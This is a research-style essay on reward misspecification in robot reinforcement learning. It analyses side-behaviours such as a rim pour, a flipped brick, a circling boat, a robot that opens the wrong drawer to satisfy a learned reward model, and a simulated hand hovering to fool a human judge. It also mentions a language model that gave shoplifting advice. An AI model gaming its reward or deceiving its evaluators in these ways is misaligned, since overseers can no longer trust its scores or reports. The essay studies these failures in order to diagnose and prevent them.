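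Premise 3 is the hardest to establish, as a case from outside robotics shows. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its developers had trained it to be harmless. The model may have seen mostly innocent questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But the developers had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have preferred the harmful answers, in which case the training signal was wrong. One of the developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were inconsistent. Shah and colleagues left the case open because the explanation depends on how people rated harmful answers in training, which can't be determined from the model's output.

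### Four tests

The most direct test is to **score both behaviours** by computing the *return*, the total reward over a rollout, for the intended pour and the rim pour under the same weights. The numbers below are invented. The return is one point for each gram the scale registers, minus a penalty for effort, with the time factor left out. In all three rim pours, the glass follows the same path and delivers 75 g to the container. They differ only in how hard the glass presses on the rim, and the force is too small to see.

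| Behaviour | Liquid inside | Scale reading | Effort penalty | Return | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended pour | 100 g | 100 g | 20 | 80 | |
| Rim pour, no contact | 75 g | 75 g | 20 | 55 | Failed optimisation |
| Rim pour, light contact | 75 g | 90 g | 10 | 80 | Underspecified |
| Rim pour, firm contact | 75 g | 105 g | 5 | 100 | Misspecified |

Without contact, the rim pour earns 25 points less than the intended pour, so the reward does not explain the behaviour. Diagnosing failed optimisation still assumes that the robot trained in this scene and that its sensors and motors worked. With light contact, the two pours earn the same because false weight and saved effort exactly offset the spilled liquid. With firm contact, the rim pour earns more, so better training would only reinforce it.

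Measured returns are rarely exactly equal, so we treat two returns as tied when the difference between them is too small to detect. If single-rollout returns had a standard deviation of 6 points, the mean of ten rollouts would have a standard error of 1.9 points, and the difference between two such means would have a standard error of 2.7 points. A difference of less than about 5 points would then count as a tie.

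**Retraining from several seeds.** A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues use seeds to separate two kinds of failure in predictors. In the first, a network can score well in training by using the wrong feature. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions that they judged cancerous, and a network trained on the photographs relied heavily on the ink. If the best predictor for the training data has to use such a feature, every well-trained network should share the defect. In the second, the training procedure is underspecified, so networks that differ only in their seed get the same training score but fail in different ways.

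Telling these causes apart in robots requires comparing returns as well as behaviour across seeds. If some seeds produce a rim pour, others a proper pour, and all earn about the same return, the reward is probably underspecified. If the rim pours earn clearly less, those runs got stuck in a local optimum. If every seed produces a rim pour, misspecification becomes more likely but not certain. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the wrong goal appeared consistently across seeds even though the reward was correct, because both goals earned the same reward in training and the algorithm's biases favoured the wrong one each time.

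The test also needs more seeds than robotics studies tend to use. If a behaviour arises in 30% of training runs, a set of three runs will not include it about a third of the time, since $0.7^3 \approx 0.34$.

**Changing the scene** and measuring the agent's score there tests for goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues note that a misspecified reward gives the unwanted behaviour a high score, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward it trained on. It helps to change one feature at a time. In one of their mazes, an agent trained only to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had evidently learned the colour more than the shape.

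Making attempts longer can be enough of a change to expose a side-behaviour. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. The agents could pick up shields for protection but earned no reward for doing so. An agent trained on 25-step attempts, where monsters were nearly always present, was then given 200-step attempts. It kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step attempts did not do this. Similarly, a pouring robot trained only with a full glass might behave oddly in the seconds after the glass is empty.

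The test has to separate a competent pursuit of the wrong goal from a breakdown. Langosco and colleagues do this formally by asking which explains a trajectory $\tau$ better, an agent that maximises some reward or a mechanism that maximises nothing:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

In a small grid world, the negative logarithms of these probabilities (lower means more probable) were 14.1 and 30 for a policy with a misgeneralised goal, and 72 and 69 for one that had lost its competence, so the formula classified only the first as goal-directed. The researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. It is far from feasible for an arm pouring liquid, so people have to judge by eye whether the movement still looks purposeful.

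Inspecting PPO's second network, which estimates future reward, instead of running these tests can mislead. Langosco and colleagues found that in CoinRun this network and the policy network had learned different wrong goals. The second network gave the highest value to states next to the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far.

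One test is to retrain the policy with a true measure of success as its objective. In a simulator, a count of the particles in the container can replace the scale reading. If rim pours disappear after retraining, the scale reward probably caused them, and if they are as common as before, the cause lies elsewhere. The comparison needs several training seeds for each reward, because changing the reward also changes how easy the task is to learn. For example, a count given only at the end of an attempt guides the robot much less than a scale reading that updates throughout.

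Errors of perception and control are simpler to check for. Feeding the policy the simulator's exact positions instead of its sensor readings tests for perception errors, and comparing the commanded motion with the arm's actual motion tests for control errors.

### What the rim pour shows

Under the reward formula, the rim pour always scores lower than a clean pour of the same speed and effort, because liquid that lands outside the container earns nothing. If the contact with the rim neither raised the scale reading nor saved effort, the robot was stuck on a worse pour than it could have learned. Van Buuren writes that such behaviours might develop into better pours with more training time or a slightly different reward. This leaves the cause open, since more time would help if the robot was stuck and a different reward would help if the original reward caused the behaviour.

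Comparing seeds does not identify the cause either. At one setting, the three training runs apparently included both a fast pour and a rim pour. If the fast pour had the higher return, the rim-pouring run got stuck at a lower return. If the rim pour had the higher return, the reward was misspecified, and the fast-pouring run got stuck while doing what the team wanted. The label for the other setting with rim pours lists only rim pours, so there is no ordinary pour under those weights to compare them with.

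Van Buuren and colleagues do not report returns for any policy, or how much liquid each one spilled, but the missing comparison may need no new training. Their logs already contain the quantities used to compute the reward. Once they had settled when the reward for liquid was given, they could take a good pour from any setting and score it with the weights of the setting that produced the rim pour.

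Goal misgeneralisation is an unlikely explanation, because the article describes no difference between the training and evaluation scenes. Moving the container would reveal little, because the robot has no camera and would pour at the old spot whatever it had learned. It would be more useful to switch off collisions between the glass and the container, so that the glass passes through the rim, and retrain. If rim pours arise in one run out of three at the mixed setting, ten new runs would all lack them by chance only 2% of the time. Their absence would therefore suggest that contact contributed to the behaviour, but the returns would be needed to show whether contact increased the reward or merely obstructed the glass.

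A perception error is harder to rule out. The robot cannot sense where the container is, so an accidental knock early in the pour could have moved the container while the robot kept pouring where it had been. The simulator tracks the container's position at every step, so a log of that position would show whether this happened.

Failed optimisation, possibly made worse by knocks of this kind, best fits the published facts. It doesn't assume that the scale registered false weight, and it is consistent with the rollouts in which much of the liquid missed the container. The returns could still contradict this explanation.

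### When the intention is vague

All of these tests assume there was an intended task. Shah and colleagues distinguish the *ideal objective*, a hypothetical objective that the designers have in mind, from the *design objective*, which they write down, and the *revealed objective*, which best describes what the system does. If the designers had nothing definite in mind until they saw the robot move, there may be no fact about whether the reward matched what they wanted.

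Krakovna and colleagues come close to this objection when they place surprising solutions on a spectrum and admit that there is no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad. People admire AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which astonished human experts and proved pivotal, but they call it a failure when a robot arm flips a Lego brick to get the reward for stacking it, even though the arm has also found a surprising way to satisfy its objective.

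The Delft team's intention was clear about spilling but less clear about speed. A rim pour that wets the table fails their stated condition against spilling, so it was known to be unwanted before anyone saw it happen. Their definition of success includes pouring as quickly as possible, yet they counted slow pours as successes. If a robot took 30 seconds, it would be hard to say whether it had violated their intention or only revealed that they had set no time limit.

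One useful test is whether people would have objected to the behaviour beforehand. Someone asked in advance whether the glass may scrape along the container will probably say no, even if they had never considered it, and it is fair to count that as part of what they intended. They may have no view on whether the glass can tip to the left until they watch a pour that looks awkward, and a specification is not faulty for leaving out a preference that did not yet exist. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating the expected behaviour as an explicit contract that a test can falsify. For a pour, the contract might allow at most 5 g outside the container and no contact with the rim. If the experimenters write it before training, they cannot adjust it to fit what the robot does.

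Finding a use for a side-behaviour later does not change the diagnosis. The team's label for rim pouring reflects a job they thought of after seeing it, and the policy may well suit that job. Determining whether the pouring reward ranked rim pouring above a proper pour still requires comparing their returns.

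## Hand-written rewards that leave part of the task unstated

Suppose a glass holds 150 g of water, and an attempt ends when the scale under the container reads 100 g. A careful robot pours 100 g into the container and keeps 50 g in the glass, while a careless one pours the same amount but spills the other 50 g. Under a reward like the Delft formula, the scores for the two pours can differ only through time and effort. The scores in the table use invented times and efforts, give one point per gram, and count the liquid once, at the end.

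| | Clean pour | Spilling pour |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the scale | 100 g | 100 g |
| Liquid on the table | 0 g | 50 g |
| Time | 6 s | 5 s |
| Time factor at $w_t = 25$ | 0.787 | 0.819 |
| Reward for liquid | 78.7 | 81.9 |
| Effort penalty | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| Return | 66.7 | 71.4 |

The spilling pour scores 4.7 points higher than the clean one because tipping the glass quickly saves a second and a little effort, and the reward doesn't count the 50 g spilled on the table. If the spilling pour took longer than about 6.5 seconds, the clean pour would score higher, but again only because of time and effort.

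Adding a spill penalty helps only if it is large enough. At 0.05 points per gram, the careless robot would lose 2.5 points and still be ahead, while 0.1 points per gram would be barely enough to put it behind.

### A measurement that something else can change

The best-known example of an incomplete reward in robot manipulation is in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The reward included 0.25 for grasping the brick. The program had no direct test for a grasp, so it checked whether the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, on the assumption that the brick could only be that high if the arm was holding it.

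While Popov and colleagues were still designing the reward, the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of grasping it. They explain that the program had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as its bottom face. Flipping the brick puts that face on top, so the arm could raise it by the brick's thickness without picking the brick up.

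Krakovna and colleagues present the flip as the arm's way of satisfying the objective of the whole stacking task. In the original paper, however, the flip earned only the grasping reward, and stacking was worth four times as much. Flipping earned as much as grasping under the faulty term and was easier, but a proper stack would still have earned more if the stacking reward was already in place. The flip also came from an early version, and the finished policy stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

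Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller description of success, in which the red brick's top face is above its bottom face and its bottom face lines up with the top of the blue brick. They add that it is easy to miss one of these conditions. Someone picturing a stacked brick may assume it is the right way up and not think to specify it.

### Weights that trade the task away

A reward can include every condition of a task and still fail because of how it weights them. In *Learning a High-quality Robotic Wiping Policy Using Systematic Reward Analysis*, Liu, Kang and Ha (2025) trained a simulated arm to wipe a surface from one waypoint to the next while pressing with a force of 60 N. At each step, the arm earns reward for touching the surface, and more for pressing at close to 60 N while moving towards the next waypoint. It loses reward for accelerating hard. It also earns a one-off reward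 for each waypoint it wipes, and an extra one for the last, which ends the attempt.

The contact and force terms are compatible, since an arm that presses at 60 N satisfies both. The conflict is between these step-by-step rewards and the reward for finishing. Let $W_q$ be the most the arm can earn per step for wiping well, and $W_T$ the reward for finishing. An arm that wipes well and never finishes earns

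$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t W_q = \frac{W_q}{1-\gamma},$$

which is $100\,W_q$ at a discount factor of 0.99. For finishing to pay better than wiping forever, $W_T$ has to exceed $\gamma W_q/(1-\gamma)$, or $99\,W_q$, however long the task takes.

A large reward for finishing, however, encourages the arm to rush. Suppose a careful wipe takes 25 steps, while a careless one jumps between waypoints, takes 10 steps and earns half as much per step. The careful wipe then scores higher only if $W_T$ is below about $140\,W_q$. If the careless wipe earns 90% as much per step, the limit drops to $107\,W_q$, and it approaches $99\,W_q$ as the difference in quality shrinks. The range of acceptable values therefore closes up when the arm has to distinguish a good wipe from a nearly good one. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward of this form is infeasible for the task.

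Both failures appeared in training. Liu and colleagues dealt with endless wiping by drawing concentric circles around each waypoint and giving the wiping reward only once per ring, so the arm gained no extra reward by lingering. Completion rose from 58% to 92% across five training seeds. The reward weights still needed adjusting, so they used a language model to read the training statistics and propose new weights for the next phase. If the arm rarely finishes, the model raises the reward for finishing, which leads to harder landings on the surface, and it can increase the penalty for those landings later. With both changes, the completion rate reached 98%.

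### Bonuses for partial progress

Popov and colleagues rewarded grasping because an arm that moves at random almost never stacks two bricks. With a reward for stacking alone, their arm learned nothing. With added bonuses for reaching and grasping, it learned to hold the brick but not to stack it. It learned the whole task once the reward also grew as it brought the held brick closer to the other one.

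Adding rewards for intermediate steps, called *reward shaping*, can create new side-behaviours. Under one draft reward, the arm would not stack the brick because it would have lost the grasping reward before it started to earn the stacking reward. In the published version, policies that stacked reliably had returns above 100 in attempts of 150 steps, so the arm must have earned the reward at every step. At the published values, an arm with 50 steps left earns 12.5 by holding the brick at 0.25 a step, but 40 if it earns nothing for ten steps and then has the bricks stacked for the other 40. If the draft used similar values, stacking was the better choice, but the arm had to get through the unrewarded steps to discover this. The shaping itself would then have caused the optimisation to fail.

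In the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, a reward for hitting green blocks along the track changed which policy was best. Krakovna and colleagues describe how the boat went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, instead of finishing the race.

One form of shaping is known to be safe. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if it is the change in some *potential* $\Phi$, a number that depends only on the state:

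$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over an attempt that ends at step $T$, everything in between cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero when the attempt ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains of the total bonus. The robot cannot influence its starting state, so the bonus shifts every policy's score by the same amount. Suppose the potential is 0.25 while the arm holds the brick and zero otherwise. The arm gains about 0.25 when it picks the brick up and loses 0.25 when it lets go, so it gains nothing overall from holding the brick. A boat that circles back to where it started also gains nothing, apart from a small effect of the discount. The guarantee fails if attempts stop at a time limit and the program does not set the final potential to zero, because an arm still holding the brick then keeps its bonus.

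Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best under the original reward, so any faults in that policy remain. If the original reward has no penalty for spilling, a shaping bonus for bringing the glass over the container won't add one.

Popov and colleagues also sped up learning without any bonus by starting attempts at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task. The arm therefore sometimes began with the brick nearly in place. The plain reward for stacking was then enough, and every training seed produced a reliable policy within a million steps.

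### When a proxy ranks two policies the wrong way round

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask in general when a proxy could lead training astray. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total under the true reward, which captures everything people want, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

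$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

The spilling pour and the clean pour are such a pair if the true reward takes off enough for the spill.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer those two. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is *unhackable*, because it never scores one cleaning plan above another that the owner prefers.

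Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy reward is safe only if the robot follows fixed plans. A robot that randomly cleans the attic half the time, and otherwise cleans nothing, averages 0.5 points on both the proxy and the owner's reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the owner's reward, so the proxy ranks the first robot higher when the owner would prefer the second.

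According to Skalse and colleagues' main theorem, if a robot may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. A policy's expected total reward is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. A small change in the policy can shift those frequencies in any direction the environment allows, so unless the two rewards agree about every such direction, some change raises one total and lowers the other. The same is true among policies that score close to the maximum, because there is still room for small changes among them. Potential-based shaping is unhackable because it preserves the whole ranking.

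This means that any reward for a pouring robot that leaves out a condition that matters will rank some possible pours in the wrong order. The robot may still learn to pour well, because the two misranked pours may both be so poor that training never settles on either, or they may differ by a single drop. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to produce hacking. Their proof also covers only finite numbers of states and actions, whereas a robot arm moves continuously.

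They conclude that preventing hacking requires limiting either the available policies or the optimisation. They prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do. Robot engineers often limit the available policies for other reasons. *Cleanly-DINO* (2026), for example, reports that a robot cannot learn table wiping directly from low-level movements without complex reward engineering, so its robot chooses only where to wipe, using ready-made motions. This restriction also leaves the robot fewer ways to wipe badly.

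Later work has tried to define reward hacking in a way that is closer to what engineers worry about. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the unhackability condition "clearly too restrictive". It argues that a definition should apply only to proxies that were reasonable to begin with and set a level of true reward below which the result counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps Skalse and colleagues' definition but applies it to just two policies, the best one for the current proxy and a reference policy. For a pouring robot, this would mean checking whether the newly trained pour is really better than one that people already trust, and ten rollouts of each might be enough.

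### Stronger learners

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how stronger learners respond to faulty rewards. They designed nine, for an Atari game and simulations of road traffic, epidemic policy and insulin dosing. For each, they defined a true reward, trained networks of different sizes on the faulty one and measured how the networks scored on both.

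In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of these it fell suddenly as the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. One reward was supposed to shorten journeys where cars join a motorway, but it measured average speed. Small networks merged their cars and slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, which raised the average speed but left the passengers stuck.

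The type of fault seems to have affected whether a reward became harmful. Four of the nine rewards included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly. Only one of these became harmful as networks grew, though another did so with longer training. The other five measured the wrong thing or covered only part of the road, and four of them became harmful. This suggests that choosing the right terms is more urgent than weighting them correctly, but the evidence is weak because there were only nine cases and the experimenters built them themselves.

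Pan and colleagues also found that the faulty rewards were positively correlated with the true ones in most cases, even for policies that had learned to exploit the difference. Checking a scale's readings against the true amount of liquid in ordinary pours would therefore not show that the scale is safe to use as a reward.

None of these experiments involved a robot arm, but two of the other changes they tested have close counterparts in pouring. Giving a simulated car finer control left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward, and better information about infections had a similar, slight effect in the epidemic simulation. An arm with faster control and better sensors than the Delft arm could pour better, but it could also exploit gaps in the reward that the slower arm never would.

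### Rewards for the outcome alone

Many groups that train vision-language-action models now use a reward of 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, instead of combining weighted terms. According to *PolicyTrim* (2026), all existing work that trains these models with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each attempt with others in a group, relies on rewards of this kind. Such a reward has no weights to get wrong and no bonuses for partial progress to exploit, but it doesn't specify how the robot should do the task.

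In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on demonstrations, then continued training in simulation with a 0-or-1 reward, which left the method unstated. In every demonstration of a task to move a can next to a pot, the robot grasps the can, carries it over and sets it down. After reinforcement learning, the robot pushed the can across the table instead. It also learned to push in tasks that involve placing one object to the left or right of another. Li and colleagues named this behaviour "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut", and present it as a discovery comparable to the new reasoning habits that language models develop when trained on outcomes.

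The robot started from demonstrations, but little in its training kept it close to them. To encourage exploration, Li and colleagues had removed the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy and made the robot's choice of actions more random. They note that grasping and pushing earn equal reward once the task is complete. But under a 0-or-1 reward, a policy's expected reward is its success rate. The reward is therefore underspecified if the robot pushes as reliably as it grasps, but pushing earns more on average if the robot often fumbles the can. Success on the can task rose from 28.1% to 61.2%, but this figure combines the two movements, so it is consistent with either explanation.

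Li and colleagues also call pushing more efficient, although their reward took no account of time. *PolicyTrim* says that 0-or-1 rewards in general ignore time, and adds a reward for saving steps. The formula Li and colleagues used may still have favoured quick successes, because it averages over the actions within an attempt, so each action in a short success influences training more than each action in a long one.

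Whether pushing the can is a failure depends on what people wanted. RLinf's *RL with RoboTwin Benchmark*, the documentation of a separate training library, describes the task as moving a can to beside the pot and does not mention grasping. The same list does specify a grip for other tasks, such as grabbing a hammer or lifting a pot with both arms. A robot that pushes the can into place has therefore done the task as described. The demonstrators always grasped the can, but they may have done so only because it was the obvious way to move it.

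Most people would probably not object to pushing a sealed can across a clear table, but they would if the can were open and full or the table scratched easily. The reward is the same in all these cases as long as the can ends up in the right place. Pushing is a side-behaviour by the definition used here because nobody planned it, though it did no evident harm in the simulated task. Li and colleagues tested physical arms on other tasks, such as stacking bowls and clicking a bell, so their tests do not show what would happen if an arm pushed a real can.

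Removing the penalty for leaving the reference policy may cause other problems. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues' method did poorly at folding a shirt and that its training sometimes broke down, and attributes this to the missing penalty. That comparison comes from the developers of a competing method.

Researchers had seen odd movements long before these models. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) includes pictures of the unnatural movements a simulated hand learned through reinforcement learning alone. People would rarely think to write "move naturally" into a reward, and it's not obvious how to measure it.

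### Rewards written by language models

A language model trained on a large amount of human text might supply the requirements that people take for granted and forget to write down. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a language model a description of the task and prompts it to write reward code. Eureka trains a robot on each version of the code, selects the best version and prompts the model to improve it. The model's feedback includes how often the robot succeeded and how much reward each term produced, but not how the robot moved.

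Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, found that a reward that omits part of the task can produce robots that succeed in the wrong way. They told a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package there. The instruction had ruled this out by asking for contact, but the reward code left out that condition. Throwing and pushing can produce similar success rates, and the model that wrote the reward had no other information to distinguish them.

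A human-written reward did no better. Lee and colleagues report in one passage that the humanoid reaches the package but fails to deliver it, and in another that it delivers the package by kicking or throwing it.

Their own system adds a model that analyses videos of the trained robot. It splits the instruction into subtasks, scores how well the robot does each one, describes what went wrong, and then revises both the subtasks and the reward code. The revisions add conditions that nobody had stated, but only after a robot has violated them. In their example, contacting the package becomes maintaining contact with both hands, and pushing becomes pushing gently.

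Lee and colleagues report that their system follows instructions much better than the alternatives, though it succeeds less often than Eureka on some tasks. A vision-language model based on GPT-4.1 did the scoring. This may have inflated the system's scores, because its rewards came from a search for behaviour that a vision-language model rates highly.

The results are more reassuring for robot arms, where both Eureka and the new system succeeded more often than human-written rewards and followed the instructions closely on 12 tabletop tasks, such as picking up objects and inserting a peg. The throwing and kicking appeared in longer tasks that involved the humanoid's whole body. Short tabletop tasks may offer fewer ways to succeed by unintended means. A peg in its hole probably got there in roughly the intended way, which is much less certain for a package that has reached its goal.

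## Learned rewards that score robots from video

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained agents on people's judgements of their behaviour instead of a hand-written reward. One simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object. Krakovna and colleagues report in a DeepMind post on specification gaming that the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the person judging it. From the camera, a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it.

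The judge presumably knew what a grasp was, so the instruction was sound. But the reward depended on how the attempt looked from one viewpoint, and an attempt can look like a grasp without being one. Krakovna and colleagues add that a network trained on human judgements can introduce its own errors by generalising poorly.

Many robotics groups now train robots without a human judge. A *reward model*, a network trained in advance, scores each attempt from its video and the written instruction, and the robot learns to maximise that score.

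### What the reward models receive and produce

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) presents one such model, built because reinforcement learning on real robots otherwise needs a person to label every attempt or an engineer to tune a reward by hand. The model takes a whole video and a task description and gives a single score from 1 to 5 at the end. A 1 means that the final state shows no relevant change, for instance because the robot handled the wrong object, and a 5 means that it meets every requirement. The scoring rules consider only the final state and ignore time, so a robot could scrape a glass along a container's rim for ten seconds and still deserve a 5.

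The main obstacle was a shortage of failures to learn from, because public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A model trained only on those is unlikely to learn to give low scores. Lee and colleagues turned successes into failures in two ways. They kept a video and changed its instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short, before the robot had finished. Together with real failures that people had scored, this gave about 45,000 training examples. The smaller of their two models was off by an average of 0.85 points on a test set that people had checked, compared with 1.45 points when it was trained without the manufactured failures.

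The larger model, RoboReward-8B, had an average error of 0.67 points, the lowest of the 22 models compared. When it supplied the reward for training a real arm, success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, and success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%. With a person giving the reward, the arm reached 75% and 90%. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, it reached only 10% and 45%. Gemini gave full marks to an attempt that left the drawer closed and to another that ended with the monkey held above the towel, a mistake similar to the one the hovering hand exploited.

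Two months later, *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model of the same name that scores the attempt as it unfolds. The model receives eight frames and the instruction, and for each frame it estimates how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and the probability that the robot has succeeded. It was trained on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. In an expert demonstration, the progress label is the fraction of the recording that has elapsed.

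That label doesn't fit a failed attempt, in which the robot may get halfway and then drop the object. Liang and colleagues therefore also train the model to pick the better of two videos. A pair might contain a success and a failure at the same task, or a demonstration and a copy of it partly run backwards. In other pairs, one video shows a task that doesn't match the instruction, and the model learns to give that video zero progress. But two tasks drawn from a million recordings will usually differ in the action and the scene as well as the object, so a model can learn to reject most mismatched videos without learning to tell one drawer from the one next to it.

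Liang and colleagues used Robometer to improve a pretrained policy on a real arm with DSRL, which adjusts the noise fed into the policy. Success on one task rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% using the smaller RoboReward model. They attribute the difference to RoboReward often giving top scores when the robot did the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object, and say these scores ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake.

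### The wrong drawer

Robometer has a similar weakness. In the preprint *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots against both reward models. They counted the robots' behaviours using the simulator's record of joints and contacts, which the reward models never receive.

In Luo and colleagues' main task, the robot is told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. It succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. If it fails and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, they count a *wrong-object failure*. All other failures form a third group, in which the robot mostly achieves very little.

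Luo and colleagues started with a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. They fine-tuned the policy with PPO for 5,040 attempts per training run, using Robometer's success probability at the last frame as the reward. In control runs, the reward was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The starting policy, algorithm and amount of training were the same, so any difference in the results comes from the reward. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

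| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 95% interval for the last figure, 1.6 ± 3.6, includes zero. Every Robometer run increased wrong-object failures by more than any control run did. If the reward made no difference, all 252 ways to divide the ten runs into two groups of five would be equally likely. Only 2 of them separate the runs completely, which gives a p-value of .008. Three more runs per reward gave the same separation.

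The success rate rose under Robometer, but it didn't show that in some successful attempts the robot also pulled out a second drawer. Over all eight Robometer runs, about half of the gain in success came from attempts in which the robot opened the middle drawer and also pulled the upper one out by more than 20 mm. Under the true signal, that share was about a quarter.

Robometer recommends a more elaborate reward, which subtracts a penalty for every step, adds the progress estimate and ends the attempt once the success probability exceeds 0.6. This reward didn't help. In a related set of drawer attempts, the success probability passed that threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also did so about 60 steps earlier on average in the failures, so the wrong drawer brought the robot fewer step penalties.

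Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm without further training, in 120 trials for each condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on true completion. The difference between the two trained groups is 14.2 percentage points, with an interval from about 4 to 25. The success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion, but 120 trials are too few to be sure that the Robometer policies really improved.

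### How a failure can grow alongside success

Robometer scored the wrong drawer about as highly as the right one on the starting policy's attempts. Its mean score was .64 for successes and .61 for wrong-object failures, a difference too small to be reliable. The reward is therefore close to underspecified, in the sense used earlier, but this near-tie does not explain why both outcomes became more common.

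The explanation comes from what training replaces. Let $p_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the starting policy produces rollout $\tau$, and $r(\tau)$ the rollout's score. Suppose that training looks for new probabilities $p(\tau)$ that raise the average score without moving too far from the old ones:

$$\max_{p}\;\sum_\tau p(\tau)\,r(\tau)\;-\;\beta\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log\frac{p(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)}$$

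The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the new policy departs from the old. The number $\beta$ sets the price of departing, so a small $\beta$ means strong optimisation. To find the maximum, we set the derivative with respect to each $p(\tau)$ to zero, with a constant $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one:

$$r(\tau)-\beta\log\frac{p(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)}-\beta-\lambda=0$$

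Solving for $p(\tau)$ gives

$$p(\tau)\;\propto\;p_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Luo and colleagues call this the *tilt*. Each rollout keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that rises with its score, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. The new share of an outcome $c$, such as opening the wrong drawer, is therefore its old share times the average factor within that outcome, divided by the average factor over all rollouts. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, and so

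$$\frac{p(c)}{p_0(c)}\;\approx\;1+\frac{\bar r_c-\bar r}{\beta}$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the outcome's mean score and $\bar r$ the mean over all rollouts. Under weak optimisation, an outcome grows if it scores above the average of everything the policy was doing before. It does not have to outscore success.

In the drawer task, the overall mean score was only .32 because more than two-thirds of the starting attempts were failures of the third kind, which scored about .18 on average. The next table shows the tilt calculation with $\beta=0.5$, an illustrative value, assuming that rollouts with the same outcome have the same score.

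| Outcome | Old share | Score | Factor $e^{r/0.5}$ | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | .61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | .18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

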